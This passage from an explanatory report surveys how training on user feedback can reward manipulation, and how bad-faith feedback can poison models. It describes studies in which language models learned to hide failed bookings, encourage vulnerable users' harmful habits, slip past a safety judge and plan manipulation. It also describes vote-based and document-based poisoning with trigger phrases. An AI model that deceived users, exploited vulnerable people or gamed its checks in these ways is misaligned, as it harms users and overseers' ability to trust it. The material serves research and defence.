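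After the 2018 change, Peretti told Facebook that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Hagey and Horwitz report that some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

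These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. But their claims are more credible because they were admitting to something unflattering and because people in several countries gave similar accounts.

Until 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, and people adapted by using such comments to push posts up the feed.

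It's less clear that ordinary users adapt in the same way. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts, and participants overestimated how normal it was to post them. This made participants more inclined to post them too. In the Bluesky experiment, however, eight weeks of engagement ranking had no significant effect on what people posted, liked or shared. Publishers and parties probably adapt faster, because they study their audience figures and depend on reaching people.

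Data on whole countries or platforms can't show how large this effect is. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with violent clashes over Catalan independence. About 14 months after Facebook's change, the analytics company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the data, cautioned that such content might have risen regardless of the algorithm.

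Comparisons with a chronological feed may understate the effect of ranking because they miss this second loop. A party that has learned to write angrier posts will send them to both feeds. Stray and colleagues expect that a better ranking would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted it, since publishers would then have a reason to write differently. Re-ranking the feeds of a few thousand volunteers gives a political party no such reason. Facebook's 2018 change did affect publishers everywhere at once, but that left no similar group under the old formula to compare them with.

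## Does the training reward deceiving or changing users?

Facebook's ranking changed what publishers wrote. A recommender might also change what its readers want, and training would favour this if it led to more clicks. When the reward depends on a person's reaction, a system can increase the reward by serving the person better or by influencing how they react, even if nobody at the company intends the influence.

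Deceiving a user can earn a reward immediately. An assistant that falsely claims to have booked a flight may get a thumbs-up within seconds, so even training that counts only the next reward can favour the lie. The benefit of changing what a user will want later arrives on later visits, so training normally favours such changes only if it counts those later rewards.

Suppose a recommender serves a left-leaning reader on two visits. On the first visit, it can show her a left-wing article, which she has a 40% chance of clicking, or an infuriating right-wing one, which she has a 10% chance of clicking. The right-wing article makes her more partisan and doubles her chance of clicking a left-wing article on the second visit.

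| First visit | Clicks expected on first visit | Clicks expected on second visit (left-wing article) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing article | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Infuriating right-wing article | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A one-step learner shows her the left-wing article first. A learner that values both visits equally shows her the infuriating article first, giving up 0.3 clicks now to make her easier to please later. If the learner discounts the second visit by a factor of $\gamma$, it still prefers the infuriating article when $0.1 + 0.8\gamma > 0.4 + 0.4\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be above 0.75.

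Few articles change anyone that much, but a smaller change can still make up for the lost clicks over more visits. If the article raises her chance of clicking from 40% to 44%, the recommender recovers the lost 0.3 clicks after eight more recommendations. If the article raises it only to 40.04%, the recommender needs 750 more. The incentive therefore depends on how easily recommendations change people and how far into the future the training counts clicks.

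### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe this problem with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. Two of its paths lead from a recommendation to a reward:

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t \qquad\qquad A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

Here $A_t$ is the recommendation, $S$ is the system's record of the user's clicks, $R$ is the reward, and $\theta$ is the user's actual interests. On the first path, the user clicks a recommendation and the system earns a reward, as the designers intended. On the second, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which changes what they click later.

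The system never observes $\theta$ directly. In the paper's example, two students have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click an article on federal politics.

User tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by changing $\theta$. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' interests. Every recommender changes people somewhat, so the second definition covers only the recommendations that a system makes because of that change.

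Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether a learner would exploit tampering. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Content from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's content later, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender trained on five types of user with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each choice in each situation.

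With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist content. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing content, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing content. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users, whom the simulation didn't allow it to polarise, mostly got what they already liked. The strategy also carried over to four types of user that were not in the training.

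A simple comparison policy, which recommended sources at random for the first ten turns and then stuck with the most-clicked one, earned about as much reward as the Q-learner. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training settled on tampering even though a policy without it could do about as well. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the comparison policy also polarised people, if only by accident. The researchers built this effect into the simulation, based on research finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. The simulation therefore shows that a standard algorithm will find and use a way to change people if one exists, but not that one exists outside the simulation.

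As a possible fix, they also consider modeling the user's interests at the start and rewarding the system for the clicks this model predicts. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user. But if a user became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep serving their old interests.

### Short-sighted training can still reward it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a simpler fix, ignoring later rewards, doesn't always work. The underlying effect, which the paper calls *auto-induced distributional shift*, is that a system changes the data it will later receive. An incentive to cause such a shift can be *hidden*, meaning that it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. Changing the training method can then reveal it.

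The test was a small game in which an agent chooses each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. A learner that counts only the current reward should defect. Defecting is the desired result here, because cooperating represents giving up reward now to change future conditions.

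With ordinary short-sighted training, the agents learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from its current reward. The copying step favored high-scoring agents, some of which scored well because they had cooperated in the previous round.

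Q-learning sometimes failed without any copying. In three of five runs, an agent that ignored future rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its reward estimates for the two actions stayed close, so it never learned that defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round.

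Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Such a system can raise its score by learning more about its users, or by losing the users who are hard to predict and narrowing the interests of the rest. In the simulation, users' interests and loyalty changed in response to what they saw, so some drift happened under every training method. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, those trained this way also caused more change at the same accuracy.

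As a remedy, the team proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any change it makes. Swapping largely restored defection in the game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

### Penalising changes in preference

A developer could instead predict how a recommender will change people and penalise the changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and simulates how they would develop under a recommender the company hasn't launched yet.

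Deciding which changes are bad is harder. The researchers avoid a full answer by naming two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the preferences a user started with, and those the user would develop if recommendations were random. The recommender then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

Each $\hat r_t$ is the value of the item the user chose, judged by their current preferences $u_t$, their starting preferences $u_0$, or their preferences under random recommendations $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count. A recommender that creates a new taste and then satisfies it scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

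The table shows results for simulated users, with all three terms weighted equally in the penalised version.

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that were worth nothing to them by their original preferences. The short-sighted version also changed users' preferences, though less, so a system can change its users without any incentive to do so. The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-term version's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that launches recommenders for gains of less than 1% would probably disagree.

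These versions trained directly on the simulated users. When the team instead used a model learned from logs, as a company would have to, the penalty still greatly reduced the unwanted shifts, and engagement fell by 14%. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which would be hard to get right for real people. The two reference points leave out many harmless changes, such as developing a taste for jazz, so the method would penalise a recommender for causing them.

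### Lying about failed bookings

Chatbots have more ways to influence people than recommenders do, because they can write anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current model talked with a language model playing the user, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team updated the model on these with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

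| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, which fails without the user seeing | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

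Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the user should make the trip at all, or keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. This is plausible for bookings, since users can't see when a request fails, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice more highly. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Notes at the start of each conversation described some as gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

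A little arithmetic explains how so small a group can matter. Suppose a harmful reply gains $g$ points with a vulnerable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. If $q$ is the chance that the current user is vulnerable, the harmful reply pays when

$$q > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

If $g$ and $l$ are equal, $q$ has to exceed 50%. A model that can't tell users apart would have a $q$ of 2% for everyone, so training would not reward harmful replies. With the notes, $q$ is close to 100% for some users and close to zero for the rest. The model's ability to identify vulnerable users therefore matters more than how many there are.

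The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In some follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the notes for the two groups differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable group even faster. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation who was vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. A chatbot that remembers past conversations would have much more information for identifying vulnerable users.

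### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer.

Those tests were poor at finding the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

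The second safeguard was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before they could be used as good examples. The team tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

Filtering backfired most clearly in the booking setting, where the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge was given the failed requests, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it often missed this gentler tactic. Filtering had removed the lies from the good examples, but users still gave bad ratings to honest admissions of failure, so training favoured responses that users rated well and the judge didn't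 flag.

Filtering failed for another reason in the therapy and politics settings. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. The remaining conversations were borderline cases that it rated harmless, but a model trained on them still produced clearly harmful replies. Rating each conversation separately can fail to show how training on the accepted ones will change the model.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much either. When the team asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It often also planned to manipulate the user, supposedly for their own benefit. Training hadn't included any written reasoning, so rewarding the replies alone had changed the justifications too.

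Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A different training method, which only imitated the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models on tasks closer to advertising. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people each chose between two versions of every message. Training then taught the models to write more like the preferred versions. In the variant of the method shown below, the models also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

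The table shows how often the trained model's messages beat the original model's, and the share of each model's messages that GPT-4o flagged as harmful.

| Type of harm | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: harmful before and after | Llama: win rate | Llama: harmful before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
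| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Some of the false claims were minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. One post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

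The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Some of the other increases are too small to rely on. For example, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 across 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. The paper's margins of error come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

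Winning and misleading are also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading with almost no gain in audience preference, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, populism and misleading sales claims still rose on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

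They also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the model became more persuasive to humans. It doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them, and a real buyer might return a case that turned out not to be silicone.

### How far do these results apply to real products?

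None of these five projects trained a system on real users' reactions. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying a model to collect real ratings would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback became better at misleading real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. They expect users to be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually has more information about its user than about a paid evaluator.

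A stronger objection is that the researchers built the weakness into the feedback. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, people who took up a harmful habit enjoyed it and then gave the chatbot better ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how often it does. The targeting result strengthens their case, because only a small minority of users need to reward harmful replies. But the chatbot must also recognise that minority, and real people's vulnerabilities may be less obvious than a note that someone is gullible.

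Real customers also find out about some lies. A traveller who arrives at a hotel and finds no reservation will be angry, and a reward that included later reactions would penalise the false confirmation. But such a reward could also encourage a chatbot to change what people want, as in the recommender simulations. The chatbot experiments provide little evidence about this risk. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. They call the behaviour they found "feedback gaming" because the model exploited users' existing weaknesses without causing lasting changes in what users wanted.

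Companies that don't train on user reactions may still use A/B tests to choose which version to release, and this also selects for whatever brings users back. The pressure is weak because each test gives roughly a yes or no on a whole update, whereas training on ratings adjusts the model using many separate conversations. But the effects can add up. Suppose a company tests 50 updates a year, each of which moves retention up or down by about 0.1% at random, with half of that variation due to usefulness and half to tricks such as flattery. Keeping only the updates that raise retention would gain it about 0.04% per test, or 2% a year, and half of this would come from the tricks. The real figure would be lower, because most tests are too noisy to detect such small changes.

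Using A/B tests to choose the version with the best retention is also a slow form of the copying step that Krueger and colleagues studied, so it could bring long-term incentives into a system whose training counts only immediate reactions. But the effect in their game was strongest with large populations and frequent copying, while a company usually compares a few versions over days or weeks. A/B testing alone therefore seems unlikely to produce elaborate manipulation. It's more likely to let through manipulation that training has already produced, as when GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in its test.

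Williams and colleagues note that two of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm, a man's suicide and another man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, involved Chai and Replika. Both were among the few services publicly known to be optimising for user feedback. The cases can't show that this training was the cause, because companion apps may attract vulnerable people and chatbots sometimes encourage harmful ideas without it.

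Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders in practice influence users' preferences in unwanted or manipulative ways. The later experiments on Facebook and X measured whether a ranked feed changes people, but not whether training favoured posts because they changed people. To test that, a platform could train two recommenders on the same data, one counting later rewards and one ignoring them, and randomly assign users to each. If user tampering was happening, surveys outside the platform would show that the tastes of people using the first recommender moved further towards whatever was easiest to satisfy.

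## What happens when users give feedback in bad faith?

*Feedback poisoning* means giving dishonest feedback to change how a system behaves for other people. Spammers have tried it on Gmail, whose filter learns partly from users' reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked.

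### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds and meant to learn from the people who talked to it. The company's website said, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Spokane Public Radio, 2016). Within hours, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay soon began tweeting similar messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

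Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack" (quoted in Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee didn't explain what the oversight was, as BBC's *Tay* also noted, or how Tay learned from its conversations.

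Tay produced many of its offensive tweets without any learning, because it would repeat a user's words on request. An article in the AI Incident Database says Microsoft had built this function in, though other accounts say nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Simple bots have the same weakness. A year before Tay, according to Fortune (2016), a Coca-Cola bot was reposting fans' messages, and Gawker Media got it to post passages from *Mein Kampf*.

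Other tweets were in Tay's own words. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". The database's article attributes the reply to language Tay had picked up from the trolls. That's plausible, but the reply could also have come from text Tay had learned before its release. None of these accounts mentions a reward or a rating, so there is no basis for calling Tay a reinforcement learner. If it did learn from the trolls, it probably did so by imitating them.

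Microsoft had reason to expect better, because its similar chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China and had caused little trouble. Vanian suggests that Chinese censorship had kept most offensive language out of XiaoIce's conversations. A chatbot's record with one group of users is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

### Meta's BlenderBot 3

Meta expected trolls when it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to American adults in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it during use, so the feedback loop was slow.

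*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months after launch. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety check flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, about 30% of users were adversarial. The researchers admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary, and the figure may not apply to other products. A small pre-launch trial with users recruited through adverts drew far less hostility than the public release, which had attracted news coverage.

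People who are rude to a chatbot may still rate it honestly. In ordinary conversations, paid annotators judged 92% of the replies users liked to be good, compared with 85% of unrated replies. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. A like in an adversarial conversation was therefore weaker evidence of a good reply, but still some evidence.

To find the dishonest raters, the team used a method from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It trained a model on some of the votes and used it to predict the rest. If a user's votes disagreed with the predictions too often, the team discarded all of that user's votes.

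| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 user votes, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| User votes after filtering | 82.0% |
| 22,928 annotator judgements | 88.8% |
| Annotator judgements and filtered user votes | 89.2% |

Filtering helped a little. Paid annotators helped much more, with about a quarter as many judgements. The comparison favours the annotators, though, because annotators also supplied the correct answers for the test.

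Meta then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, to produce more replies that a reward model scored as good and fewer that it scored as bad. Annotators rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%, and the share that users gave a thumbs-up rose from 2.1% to 3.5%. A company can apparently learn something useful from its users even when some of them are hostile. But the reward model also used annotators' judgements and separate safety data, so it's unclear how much the troll filter contributed.

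Ju and colleagues tested several filters for bad-faith feedback in simulations where a classifier learned from users' labels which messages were offensive. With only honest users, the trained classifier was wrong 4% of the time. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. The best filter, which removed the most suspicious users and then suspicious labels from everyone else, reduced it to 12%.

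No filter helped against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages and label them all safe. These trolls raised the error rate to 21%, and most of the filters raised it further, in one case to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest the filters failed partly because nobody in the data had labelled such messages correctly. A filter that learns from users' labels can't easily detect false ones without correct labels on similar messages.

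### Planting false facts with votes

Trolls who want to embarrass a chatbot usually want people to notice, but a more careful attacker might try to change its answers on one subject and leave everything else alone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study, tested whether an ordinary user could do this. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but couldn't edit the answers or the training data. They used prompts that sometimes led the model to give a false or unsafe answer, and voted for that answer when it appeared.

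The researchers simulated these votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and used KTO to train an open model with 7 billion parameters on the mix. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. In a product, all users would then get the retrained model.

Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. After training, the model also chose insecure code over a safe alternative 53% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the attack.

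Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the danger, since guessing between two options would already produce the false answer 50% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model went back to its earlier answers, even when up to 2,000 of its 5,000 training examples were hostile. When 5,000 of 10,000 were hostile, it gave false answers 16% of the time. So the study gives little evidence that one person's votes could make a chatbot state a falsehood in answer to an open question.

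The coding attack is more worrying because it also worked on open-ended tasks. The trained model disabled a security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

The result also depends on the training method. With DPO, the false option appeared about 11% of the time in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. The researchers describe these effects as comparable to the KTO results, but the DPO effects are much smaller. The researchers also couldn't test the safeguards that commercial chatbots may have, and a single account casting 200 similar votes would be fairly easy to spot.

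### Why scale protects less than it seems

A few hostile votes can dominate the feedback on a narrow topic, even at a company that collects a huge number of votes. Suppose a company collects a million votes, 20 of them hostile. Those 20 are 0.002% of the total and would hardly matter if they were spread evenly over every subject. But an attacker can aim all 20 at one topic, such as a rare disease or a small company. If only 25 votes concern that topic, 80% of them are hostile.

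More traffic weakens the attack only slowly. If the number of honest votes doubled and the attacker did nothing more, the topic would have 10 honest votes against the same 20 hostile ones. The company would need more than four times its original traffic before honest votes outnumbered hostile ones on that topic, and by then the attacker could have added a few more. The rest of the feedback is mostly irrelevant, because a vote on a pasta recipe doesn't offset a vote for a false claim about a disease.

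Hillel and colleagues found this pattern for false financial news. With only 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. They concluded that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples and much less on their share of the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same for a different attack. They planted documents that taught models to write gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were not enough. Unlike voters, these attackers wrote the training text themselves, but their trigger phrase was like a rare topic because no honest data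 contradicted it. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The 25-vote example overstates the risk in one way, because a language model doesn't keep a separate tally for each topic. A few bad votes may not override what it learned before, as the open questions about the invented animal showed. But pooling all the votes into one total doesn't always prevent manipulation. In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred new votes could move a model up the rankings. Models ranked close together may be only a few votes apart.

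### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to limit how much one person can contribute. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each additional example less weight. If one person cast all 20 hostile votes in the example above, a cap of two per topic would leave two hostile votes against five honest ones. The cap also reduces the influence of honest users who give a lot of feedback, such as a specialist who corrects dozens of answers about one disease.

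An attacker can get around a cap by using more accounts. Ten accounts would restore all 20 votes, and Bursztein points out that such limits have helped to create a black market in fake accounts. Limits also do little against a crowd. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a limit of one rating each wouldn't have stopped them.

Delaying the use of feedback gives a company time to look for sudden bursts of votes and coordinated accounts. Tay had no such protection if it learned as it went, while Meta could study months of BlenderBot 3 data before training on it. But delay also makes the model slower to learn from honest users and makes its data more off-policy, and it only helps if someone uses the time to check the votes. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* worked on stored feedback, so waiting a month before training on the same votes would have made no difference.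 Tests before release can catch some of what gets through, but only if they cover the subject the attacker chose.

Outlier detection flags users whose votes don't fit the usual pattern, and it can catch attackers who stay under a cap. But it can also flag honest people with unusual needs. Suppose most users like answers with tables, but a blind user's screen reader garbles them. She rates ten answers and gives a thumbs-down to the six that contain tables. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees with its predictions more than half the time would discard all ten of her votes. If it does this to everyone like her, the company will wrongly conclude that tables work for all its users.

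In simulations by Ju and colleagues, the filter that worked best against ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when every user was honest. A gentler filter, which weighed each label's plausibility against the user's overall record, left the rate at 4%. But when trolls were present, its error rate was 15%, compared with 12% for the first filter. A developer who doesn't know how many trolls there are can't tell which filter is better.

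Outlier detection is also weakest on rare topics. When 20 of a topic's 25 votes are hostile, the five honest votes look like the outliers, and a filter that compares votes within the topic might remove them.

Trusted raters can counter this kind of false majority because their judgements don't depend on the other votes. But they are expensive, and their guidelines may not match what users want. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could also infiltrate the contractors who supply training data. A general annotator may know no more about a rare disease than the chatbot does, so the company would need a specialist. It can't hire specialists for every subject, but it could use them on topics where a handful of recent votes would noticeably change the model's answers.

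## How can drift be caught and limited?

Caps and filters help against dishonest feedback, but honest feedback can also make a model worse, as happened with Meta's hearts and OpenAI's thumbs ratings. Over many updates, this produces drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose. A company can limit drift during training by changing the reward. At release, it can test each version for drift and be ready to withdraw it.

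### Weights and limits

The simplest way to protect a quality that users' reactions don't measure is to give it a weight in the reward, as Meta did with helpfulness and safety. The weight determines how much engagement can make up for a loss in that quality. Suppose a misleading answer loses 3 points for being misleading and gains at most 2 for engagement. The model then has no incentive to mislead. If users' tastes change and such answers start to gain 4 points, the penalty will be too small, and the team won't be able to tell from the formula.

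The alternative is to fix a limit and let the price vary. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a well-known version, Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. Leaving out the KL penalty, the aim is to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

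where $r$ is an answer's reward, $c$ is its cost and $d$ is the limit on average cost. In practice, each answer earns $r - \lambda c$, where the price $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average cost $\bar c$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar c - d))$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that while the model exceeds its limit on unsafe behaviour, the multiplier grows and strengthens the penalty for that behaviour. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

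In the example, suppose each misleading answer counts as 1 toward a limit of 2% of answers, and the penalty starts at 3. When misleading answers begin to gain 4 points, their share rises to 5%. With $\eta = 10$, the penalty rises by $10 \times (0.05 - 0.02) = 0.3$ a round, so after four rounds it is 4.2, which exceeds the 4-point gain. Until then, users get too many misleading answers. A larger step would shorten this period, but the penalty could then overshoot and make the model needlessly cautious.

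Kuaishou's video-ad generator used adjustable penalties of this kind. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines both approaches in one formula, with fixed weights for goals the team is willing to trade off and multipliers for requirements. That division seems sensible, because a team might accept slightly longer answers in return for more detail but probably doesn't want to trade accuracy for watch time at any fixed rate.

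A limit on a learned score also needs a fixed zero point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that pairwise comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score fits the data equally well. If annotators only say which of two answers is more harmful, a limit such as an average harm score below 2 has no fixed meaning. To set the zero point, annotators also have to say whether individual answers are acceptable.

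A more serious problem is that the limit usually applies to an average. A 2% rate of harmful answers could mean that every user occasionally gets one, or that 2% of users get only harmful answers. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned something close to the second pattern. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is too high, but acknowledges that this still enforces safety on average, not for each answer. Some newer methods constrain the whole distribution of costs. A separate limit for vulnerable users would be more direct, but the company would have to know who those users are.

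A constraint can't correct a cost model that misses the harm. In the booking experiment, a multiplier based on the judge could have stayed low while the model talked users out of booking. There is also little public evidence from live products. The language-model test in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, used a model with 70 million parameters and stored reward and cost models.

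### Penalising uncertain scores

Training finds answers that a reward model overrates, and these are often unlike anything in its training data. One defence is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty where they disagree:

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \bar r - k\sigma$$

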